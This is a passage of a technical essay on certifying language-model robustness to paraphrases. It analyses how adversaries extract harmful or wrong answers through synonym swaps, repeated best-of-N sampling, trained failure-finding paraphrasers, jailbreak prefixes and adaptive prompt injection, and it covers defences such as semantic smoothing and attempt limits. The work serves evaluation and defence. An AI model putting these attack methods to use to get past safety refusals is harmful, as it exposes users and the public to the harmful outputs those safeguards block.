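If one in 1,000 paraphrases drawn from $P$ fails, the closest distribution to $P$ in relative entropy that always fails is $P$ restricted to those failures, at 6.9 nats. That is a small shift for all but very short texts. In a 20-word paraphrase, a generator reaches a factor of 1,000 by making each word just 1.41 times as likely as $P$ does. The same shift looks extreme in total variation and squared Hellinger distance, which are both near their maximum, at 0.999 and about 0.97. Tightening the test a thousandfold, to a failure rate of one in a million, only doubles the relative entropy to 13.8 nats, or a factor of 2 per word.

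Smaller shifts can also weaken the guarantee. Moving 5% of the probability onto the failing wordings, with the proportions otherwise unchanged, is a shift of only 0.15 nats.

If the failing 0.1% were exactly the paraphrases in one dialect, people who always write in that dialect would get a failure every time, without bad luck or anyone intending harm. An adversary could produce the same distribution by drawing repeatedly from $P$ and keeping only the failures.

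### The least favourable distribution in a set

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, respond to the same uncertainty by not relying on one distribution. They define a set $\mathcal{Q}$ of permitted distributions and use the lowest probability of success that any of them gives:

$$R_{\mathcal{Q}}(x) = \inf_{Q \in \mathcal{Q}} \Pr_{x' \sim Q}[\text{the model is correct on } x'].$$

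Worst-case robustness is 1 for an input if the worst-case claim holds and 0 if it doesn't. If $\mathcal{Q}$ contains the fixed distribution $P$, the measures have a definite order:

$$\text{worst-case robustness} \;\le\; R_{\mathcal{Q}}(x) \;\le\; \text{probability of success under } P.$$

If a model has no failures, it succeeds under every distribution, so the first inequality holds. If it has any failure, its worst-case score is 0, and the inequality holds because a probability can't be negative. The second inequality holds because $P$ is one of the candidates for the minimum.

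The first two measures are equal if $\mathcal{Q}$ contains every distribution, because it then includes distributions that always return the same text. If one wording causes a failure, the distribution that always returns that wording gives a success probability of 0. For the chatbot that fails on 3 of 1,000 paraphrases, uniform sampling gives 99.7%, but the least favourable distribution and the worst-case measure both give 0%.

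Wang and colleagues tested the idea on image classifiers. They trained a small network to produce random noise that made a classifier fail as often as possible, with a cap on the change to each pixel. The noise came from a mixture of several normal distributions, which could depend on the image and its label. They then drew fresh noise and counted how often the classifier was still right, using only images that it had labelled correctly without noise. These are the results for one network, ResNet18, on the small photographs of CIFAR-10:

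| Largest change to a pixel (scale of 0 to 255) | Uniform noise | Learned noise | Deliberate attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 99.7% | 96.8% | 34.9% |
| 8 | 99.3% | 91.0% | 6.3% |
| 16 | 97.3% | 76.3% | 0.1% |

Across twelve combinations of network and dataset at the largest setting, success rates were 52% to 87% with learned noise, 75% to 97% with three standard kinds of noise, and at most about 7% under attack. A classifier that looks safe under ordinary noise can be much less safe under random noise with a less favorable distribution.

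The search used by Wang and colleagues may not find the least favourable distribution, so their measure may be less conservative than they present it. The search considers only mixtures of normal distributions and can stop at a local minimum even among those. Allowing the noise to depend on more information should never raise the minimum. Yet the score at the largest setting was 64.9% when the noise depended only on the label and 76.3% when it could also depend on the image, so the second figure is at least 11 points too high. A guarantee needs a proven lower limit on the success rate, but this kind of search gives only an upper limit on the minimum.

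### Back to the worst case

The same thing happens with paraphrases as the set of distributions grows. Let the set contain every $Q$ under which no text is more than $M$ times as likely as under $P$. The highest failure rate in the set is $\min(1, Mp)$. In the running example it is 0.1% for $M = 1$, 1% for $M = 10$, 10% for $M = 100$ and 100% for $M = 1{,}000$. The highest rate is also the failure rate among the worst $1/M$ of paraphrases under $P$, so conditional value at risk is already a guarantee over a set of distributions. With no limit on $M$, the highest rate is 100% if the sampler can produce a failing text and 0% if it can't, which is the original worst-case claim with the sampler's support as the perturbation set.

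With sets based on total variation or Hellinger distance, whether the texts keep their meaning becomes a problem much sooner. With $t = 0.05$, $Q$ may put 5% of its probability on any text, including nonsense or a question about something else. Part of the 5.1% limit therefore allows for failures on texts that are not paraphrases. To remove that part, someone has to state which texts $Q$ may contain, which sampling was supposed to make unnecessary.

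A modest alternative is to test with several samplers. Suppose a tester draws 459 paraphrases from each of five samplers, with different generators and styles, and finds no failures. Each sampler then has a failure rate of at most 1% at 99% confidence, and this limit holds for all five together at 95% confidence. It also covers any mixture of the five, because the mixture's failure rate is a weighted average of theirs. The tester doesn't need to measure the distance between distributions or know how often users write in each style. But the limit doesn't cover a group of users who favour one part of a sampler's output, or wordings that none of the five produces.

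## What can an adversary do who chooses the wording?

A distributional guarantee limits how often a random draw from the sampler causes a failure. An adversary can instead search for a failing wording among those the sampler might produce, keep drawing until one fails, or write a text the sampler would never produce. The guarantee limits their chance of success only if they draw at random and stay within a stated number of tries.

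### Twenty-five swaps

Suppose a classifier correctly flags a message as harmful. The message contains 25 words that each have two synonyms, one that raises the classifier's score by 1 and one that lowers it by 1. The verdict flips to "harmless" if the score falls by at least 15. If all 25 words are replaced, this requires the lowering synonym in at least 20 places.

A sampler that picks each synonym at random can produce $2^{25}$ paraphrases, about 33.6 million. Only 68,406 of them flip the verdict, so the failure rate is 0.2%. An adversary who knows each synonym's effect can choose every one to lower the score, which brings it to −25 and always flips the verdict.

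Random swaps mostly cancel out, while the adversary's swaps all push in the same direction. The total of the random swaps has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{25} = 5$, so −15 is three standard deviations from the average. The gap in success rates widens as the text gets longer. With 50 such words and a threshold of −30, random paraphrases succeed about once in 84,000 draws, and the adversary still succeeds every time. A tester who drew 2,995 paraphrases of the longer message would see no failures 96% of the time, and would then correctly certify a failure rate below 0.1%.

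The adversary needs some way to learn which synonyms lower the score. If the classifier returns its score, they can change one word at a time and need at most 26 queries. If it returns only the verdict, most single swaps have no visible effect, and choosing synonyms at random takes about 490 tries on average.

The same square root appeared much earlier in image research. In *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) compared the smallest change to an input that flips its label with the largest random change that flips it no more than, say, 1% of the time. For linear classifiers, which add up weighted inputs, they proved that the random change is larger by a factor proportional to $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is how many numbers make up the input. At the 1% tolerance, the factor is between about $0.31\sqrt{d}$ and $1.07\sqrt{d}$.

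They also measured the gap on a classifier that distinguishes handwritten 4s from 5s. On average, a chosen change of size 0.08 was enough to flip the label, but the classifier could withstand random changes of size 0.97. The average distance from an image to the nearest image of the other digit was 0.72, so random noise larger than the difference between a 4 and a 5 usually did not change the label, but a chosen change one-ninth the size of that difference was enough to flip it. Two more flexible classifiers withstood larger changes of both kinds, but the random changes they withstood were still more than ten times as large as the chosen ones.

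The $\sqrt{d}$ factor is only a rough guide for text, because language models aren't linear and the effect of one synonym can depend on the words around it. The gap for a given model could be smaller or larger, and we can't tell which from a low failure rate on random paraphrases.

### Drawing until something fails

An adversary who can't search efficiently can still try many times. If each try is an independent draw with failure rate $p$, the chance of at least one failure in $N$ tries is

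$$1-(1-p)^N.$$

If each randomly sampled paraphrase has a $p = 0.1\%$ chance of causing a failure, an adversary who draws paraphrases independently has a 9.5% chance of finding at least one failure after 100 tries, 63% after 1,000 and 95% after 2,995. A tester also needs 2,995 draws, all without failures, to certify with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most 0.1%.

A pass therefore offers little protection against an adversary who can draw as often as the tester did. Before testing starts, the chance that a chatbot will pass all $n$ of the tester's draws and then fail at least once in the adversary's next $n$ draws can be as high as 25%. If the adversary can draw ten times as often as the tester, this chance can be as high as 72%. By comparison, the chance of passing 299 draws and then failing a single further draw can only be as high as 0.12%.

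The adversary may not need new wordings. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) submitted identical prompts 100 times at each temperature and found non-zero failure rates at every setting. The rates rose modestly with temperature. Tests with only a few repetitions gave estimates close to zero.

The formula assumes a single failure rate, but some questions are much easier to break than others. Suppose $p$ varies across questions according to a Beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions for numbers between 0 and 1. With parameters $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 49.5$, the average failure rate is 1%, but half the questions have rates below 0.46% and about a third have rates above 1%. The share of questions that have failed at least once after $N$ tries each is

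$$1 - \frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)\,\Gamma(\beta+N)}{\Gamma(\beta)\,\Gamma(\alpha+\beta+N)},$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions.

| Tries per question | Every question has $p = 1\%$ | $p$ varies, average 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 8.8% |
| 100 | 63% | 43% |
| 1,000 | more than 99.99% | 78% |
| 10,000 | practically 100% | 93% |

The variation between questions hardly matters when the adversary has few tries, but after many tries the weak questions have already been broken and the resistant ones are left. Among questions that have survived 100 tries, the average failure rate is 0.33%.

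*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan et al., 2025) explains this pattern. For any one question, the chance of surviving $N$ tries falls exponentially. But if failure rates across questions follow a Beta distribution, the share of questions that survive falls more slowly, in proportion to $N^{-\alpha}$. With $\alpha = 0.5$, ten times as many tries cut the surviving share to about a third.

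They checked this against records of repeated attempts to get harmful answers from several models, including versions of Claude, GPT-4 and Gemini, on 159 requests. Individual requests followed the exponential curve, and for most models the average followed the slower one. The exception was Llama 3 8B, for which every request succeeded within the permitted attempts, so no group of highly resistant requests slowed the average.

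Ignoring variation between questions can cause large forecasting errors. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026) predicted how often at least one of several attempts at a question would be correct. In one setting, the simple formula predicted 90.1%, a version that modeled the variation with a Beta distribution predicted 52.1%, and the observed figure was 51.4%. The second version also corrected the average success rate, so the variation accounts for only part of the difference between the predictions.

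The slower curve applies to an adversary who needs a failure on one particular question. An adversary who will accept any failure can move to a new question after each try. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) treats the two cases separately. When each try uses a new question, only the average failure rate matters, and the chance of at least one failure in 100 tries in the example above is 63% rather than 43%.

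An adversary who can identify the weak questions does even better. In the same example, one question in a hundred has a failure rate of 6.5% or more, and 20 tries on such a question succeed at least 74% of the time. The extreme-value forecasts described earlier are meant to estimate how high the failure rate of the worst of many questions will be. To help find the weak questions themselves, *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) ranks prompts that have not yet failed, using observable properties such as their language and their similarity to one another. Both testers and adversaries can use such a ranking to decide which prompts get more draws.

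Finding one wording that causes a failure can be enough, because the adversary can often reuse it. It will keep working under deterministic decoding until someone changes the system, and under random decoding it may cause failures far more often than the average paraphrase from the sampler. The adversary can also share the wording with others, who then succeed without searching.

### Learning which wordings fail

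Even among a handful of ordinary paraphrases, a model can perform much worse on some than it does on average. In *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models*, Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write ten paraphrases of each request in a set of user requests, then had people check and correct them. They scored each answer by the estimated chance that a judge would prefer it to an answer from GPT-4. The table shows the results for Llama-2-70B-chat, an open model from 2023.

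| Number of wordings | Average worst score | Average best score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.2 | 29.2 |
| 2 | 21.0 | 37.3 |
| 5 | 14.0 | 47.6 |
| 11 | 9.4 | 54.9 |

Cao and colleagues chose ten paraphrases because they think the worst score levels off by then. But it was still falling by about half a point with each added wording, so the worst score an adversary could find is probably lower. Part of the fall would occur even if wording made no difference, though, because the lowest of 11 noisy scores tends to be lower than a single one.

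They also tried to predict which wording would be the worst and mostly failed. Neither the probability the model gave to a wording nor the model's internal activity was a useful guide. Models asked which of two wordings would produce a better answer did little better than chance. Even when the choice was between the best and worst wordings, the best model was right only 59% of the time.

All three Llama models had the same worst wording for only 2% of requests, compared with about 0.8% expected by chance with 11 wordings per request. An adversary in 2024 who wanted the worst wording for a particular model therefore had to try wordings on that model.

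*Hallucination-R1* trains a small paraphraser to find wordings that cause errors, instead of searching for them by blind trial and error. The first stage of training rewards paraphrases that are faithful and varied, and the second adds a reward for those that a question-answering model answers incorrectly. A judge model gives no reward to any paraphrase that changes the meaning. The paper then tests the paraphraser against other models, using questions that those models answered correctly in the original wording.

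The paraphraser had learned only from the mistakes of Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, but its paraphrases also defeated much stronger ones. GPT-5, which OpenAI has since replaced, resisted best:

| Question set | Failed on a single paraphrase | Failed on at least one of five | Expected if all questions were equally vulnerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQuestions | 9.9% | 26.0% | 41% |
| PopQA | 8.3% | 17.6% | 35% |
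| TruthfulQA | 6.2% | 14.6% | 27% |

The last column applies the simple formula to the single-paraphrase rate. The observed figures are much lower, so GPT-5's failures were concentrated in certain questions, as in the Beta example. Some of this clustering may occur because paraphrases of the same question resemble each other.

These failure rates don't show how much the training helped, because the comparison with an untrained paraphraser covers three smaller models on TruthfulQA but not GPT-5. For LLaMA-3.1-8B, the failure rate on a single paraphrase was 34.0% with the untrained paraphraser and 55.1% with the trained one. Training also raised the share of faithful paraphrases from 65% to 87%, and only faithful paraphrases could count as failures. Dividing by those shares gives failure rates of roughly 53% and 63% per faithful paraphrase, so about half of the increase came from keeping the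 meaning more often.

An adversary might not need to train a paraphraser. Against Qwen2.5-7B, DeepSeek-V3, with no special training, caused failures on 50.8% of single paraphrases, compared with 45.5% for the trained paraphraser. All the paraphrasers were instructed to look for wordings that expose weaknesses, so these results don't show how often neutrally sampled paraphrases would cause failures.

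The judge's mistakes also matter more for strong models. It accepted 87% of the TruthfulQA paraphrases as faithful, while human annotators accepted 83% in a sample of 100 questions. That difference could be due to chance. If it is real, unfaithful paraphrases could account for a large part of GPT-5's 6.2%, but not of the much higher rates for weaker models.

Paraphrases that caused failures were similar in length and grammatical complexity to harmless ones, so a filter on those features would not remove them. Training the target model on such paraphrases worked better. It raised the share of SimpleQuestions items that Qwen3-8B answered correctly in every faithful wording from 6.1% to 16.9%. This share rose by a similar amount on paraphrases from DeepSeek-V3, so the model had not just adapted to one paraphraser's style. The share that it answered correctly in at least one wording fell from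 38.3% to 35.4%. The test used the original paraphraser, but an adversary could train a new one against the improved model.

### Texts the sampler never writes

A certificate doesn't cover texts outside the sampler's support. A sampler that writes fluent English will not produce a message that mixes two languages, misspells every other word or puts the question after three pages of fiction, but an adversary can send one. In Chaudhary and colleagues' bias tests, for example, a known jailbreak placed before the prompts roughly halved GPT-3.5's share of unbiased responses. A certificate for paraphrases of the prompts alone would have been accurate but would not have revealed this drop.

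It makes little difference in practice whether the sampler gives a text a probability of zero or of one in a trillion, because no test of realistic size will include it. The bounds on shifts between distributions don't help, because nothing limits how far the adversary's distribution is from the tested one.

Testers sometimes add known attacks to the sampler, but an adversary can see which attacks a defence stops and use others. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) and *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) both report that defences that performed well in fixed tests failed against attackers who adapted to them.

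### People who don't search, and limits on those who do

Many harmful requests come from people who type a request in their own words without optimising it. If the model refuses, they give up or try once or twice more. If the sampler produces wording like theirs, the failure rate is the right measure for them. If 10,000 people each send one such request and the failure rate is 0.1%, about ten will get a harmful answer. Halving the failure rate would prevent about five of those answers, even if it did nothing to stop a determined attacker.

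That calculation depends on people choosing their words independently. If one attacker finds a wording that always works and 100 of the 10,000 copy it, there will be about 110 harmful answers. The company can reduce that number by watching for repeated texts and fixing the failures they reveal, but its earlier certificate no longer applies to the messages it receives.

A company can also limit the number of attempts. With a failure rate of 0.1%, someone who gets 20 random tries before the company blocks the account has a 2% chance of success, compared with 63% for someone who gets 1,000. This gives a way to choose the size of the test. To show with 95% confidence that $N$ random tries will succeed at most 5% of the time, a tester needs

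$$\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.95} \approx 58$$

times as many passing draws as the adversary has tries. A limit of 20 attempts requires 1,169 draws without a failure, and a limit of 100 requires 5,841.

The tester should do this calculation for each question that matters, since the model can do well on average and still be weak on one of them. The calculation also treats the adversary's tries as random draws from the tested sampler. In the example with 25 swaps, 20 random tries would have only a 4% chance of success, but an adversary who knew which synonyms to choose would need one try.

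Limits work best when the company can count an adversary's attempts and the adversary has nowhere else to practise. If each account allows 20 tries, someone with 50 accounts has 1,000. If the model's weights are public, they can search on their own computer for as long as they like and send only the wording that worked. With a closed model, they can practise on a similar open one. Cao and colleagues' results suggest that the worst wording for one model is usually not the worst for another, but the adversary needs only a bad wording, and *Hallucination-R1* found wordings that transferred between models.

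A limit on attempts also requires a way to recognise them. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* extends its formulas to streams in which only some messages are harmful. If one message in ten is harmful, 1,000 messages carry about the same risk as 100 harmful ones. This lower risk per message is reassuring for a company if the harmless messages come from ordinary users, but if an adversary sends them to hide an attack, they only slow it down. A limit on total messages would inconvenience everyone, and a limit on refused requests would depend on the model refusing the right ones.

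### Paraphrasing the incoming message

The defender can use random paraphrases too. If a failing wording is rare among its neighbours, the defender can reword each incoming message several times and act on the majority result. Ji, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing*, built such a defence for chatbots:

1. A language model rewrites the incoming message several times. It may paraphrase, summarise or translate it, correct its spelling, or make one of three other changes.
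2. The chatbot answers every version.
3. A judge decides whether each answer is a refusal, and the majority determines whether the system will refuse.
4. The system returns a randomly chosen answer from the majority.

A small network learns which changes to apply to each message. It tends to summarize suspicious messages, which removes much of an attacker's careful wording, and to make lighter changes to harmless ones.

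Ji and colleagues tested the defence on 50 harmful requests, first with attacks prepared against the undefended chatbot and then with attacks that could adapt to the defence. The table shows the percentage that succeeded with two attack programs, A and B.

| Chatbot and attack | Prepared attack, no defence | Prepared attack, with defence | Adaptive attack, no defence | Adaptive attack, with defence |
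|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B, A | 100% | 20% | 76% | 34% |
| Vicuna-13B, B | 100% | 26% | 90% | 42% |
| Llama-2-7B, A | 86% | 24% | 16% | 2% |
| Llama-2-7B, B | 76% | 0% | 36% | 18% |
| GPT-3.5, A | 92% | 28% | 52% | 20% |

The defence reduced the success rate every time, but in four of the five rows it stopped a smaller share of the adaptive attacks than of the prepared ones. For Vicuna, a third or more of the requests still succeeded. These models are old, and current ones might do better or face better attacks.

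The defense reduced performance in ordinary use by varying amounts. On an instruction-following test, GPT-3.5's score fell from 60.8% to 58.7%, while Llama-2's fell from 44.7% to 31.1%. The defender also has to generate several rewrites and answers for every message.

These success rates are measured, not certified, so a stronger attack might do better. Low success against a randomised defence can also be misleading, because randomness can make failures harder to find without removing them. For this reason, Chen and colleagues treat their own result as a loose estimate of true robustness. They ran their strongest attack on three open models with defences that randomly alter the input, and the models still refused at least 62% of harmful requests.

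Cao and colleagues also tested voting by averaging the model's word choices over all 11 wordings of a request. For Llama-2-70B-chat, this raised the worst score from 9.4 to 31.4, slightly above the average for single wordings. For the 13B version, the score with voting was 17.3, well above the worst single wording but below the average of 24.0.

The improvement in the worst score comes partly from the experiment's design. Whichever of the 11 wordings the user sends, the vote uses the same 11, so the answer can't change. In real use, a message with a twelfth wording would produce its own set of paraphrases, and the vote over those could give a different answer.

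### What a vote would need to become a proof

Let $D_x$ be the distribution of versions that the defender makes from an incoming message $x$, and let $g(x)$ be the probability that the model handles one of those versions correctly. An adversary replaces $x$ with $x'$, so the versions now come from $D_{x'}$. If the total variation distance between the two distributions is $t$, the earlier bound on failure rates gives

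$$g(x') \ge g(x) - t.$$

Suppose $g(x) = 90\%$ and $t = 30\%$. The model will then handle at least 60% of the versions of $x'$ correctly, so a vote with enough versions will almost certainly be correct. This becomes a worst-case certificate if the defender can prove that $t$ is at most 30%, meaning that the two distributions overlap by at least 70%, for every $x'$ that the adversary may send. SAFER proves such a bound from the overlap between lists of related words.

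Chen and colleagues calculate the overlap for random changes to tokens. In the simplest case, the defender blanks out each token with probability $b$, independently of the others. If the adversary has replaced $d$ tokens, the versions of $x$ and $x'$ match whenever the defender happens to blank all $d$ of them. This has probability $b^d$, so

$$g(x') \ge g(x) - (1 - b^d).$$

The calculation needs no knowledge of the language model or of which tokens the adversary chose. The price is that the overlap disappears quickly:

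| Replaced tokens | $b = 10\%$ | $b = 25\%$ | $b = 90\%$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 25% | 90% |
| 2 | 1% | 6.3% | 81% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 0.4% | 66% |

A majority vote needs an overlap above 50%. Only the last of these settings provides it, and that setting blanks out nine in ten tokens, which usually makes a message unreadable.

Chen and colleagues blanked out 10% of the tokens in each altered version of a message. They certified a safety detector that flags the message if its average score over the altered versions exceeds 0.0046%, rather than requiring a majority. They chose this threshold using harmless prompts. With GPT-4o as the detector, the certificate covered an average of 2.00 replaced tokens, or 2.02 when they used random tokens instead of blanks. Each certificate used a million altered versions of one request. In a check on several configurations, raising the threshold to 10%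 reduced the average number of tokens covered to zero.

Two token replacements may be close to the most that a certificate of this kind should cover. Chen and colleagues estimated how many tokens someone could replace in each request before it might stop being harmful, and the average was 2.12. The limitation comes from counting tokens, since replacing three words can make a dangerous request harmless, while a paraphrase can replace every word and leave the request just as dangerous. The certificate also doesn't cover insertions or deletions.

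Several other methods have similar limits. Certified Semantic Smoothing, the method in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026), certifies robustness to a number of changed tokens and assumes that the adversary leaves certain structural tokens alone. The radius in *CluCERT* is also measured in changed words. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives a formula for the success of SmoothLLM, a defence that votes over copies with random character changes. The formula assumes that the attack stops working once enough characters change, which need not hold for an attack written in plain sentences.

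Nobody knows how to prove a useful overlap when a language model writes the paraphrases. With an open paraphraser, a defender could estimate $t$ for one pair of messages from the model's token probabilities, much as Price and colleagues do for two models. But a certificate needs a limit that holds for every message the adversary might send, including ones written to make the paraphraser behave strangely. The paraphraser is itself a neural network whose output can change sharply after a small change in input. Chen and colleagues call it an open challenge to certify with noise that depends on the text, and a paraphraser's changes depend on the whole text.

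Overlap between paraphrases could be high. "Are you a robot?" and "Am I speaking with a person?" might both often become "Is this a bot?", and a paraphraser that turned every version of the question into that one sentence would make $t$ zero. The chatbot would then need to answer only one wording correctly. But to certify this, the defender would have to prove that the paraphraser works on every rewording of the question. That is a worst-case guarantee over the same set of rewordings that nobody has been able to define.
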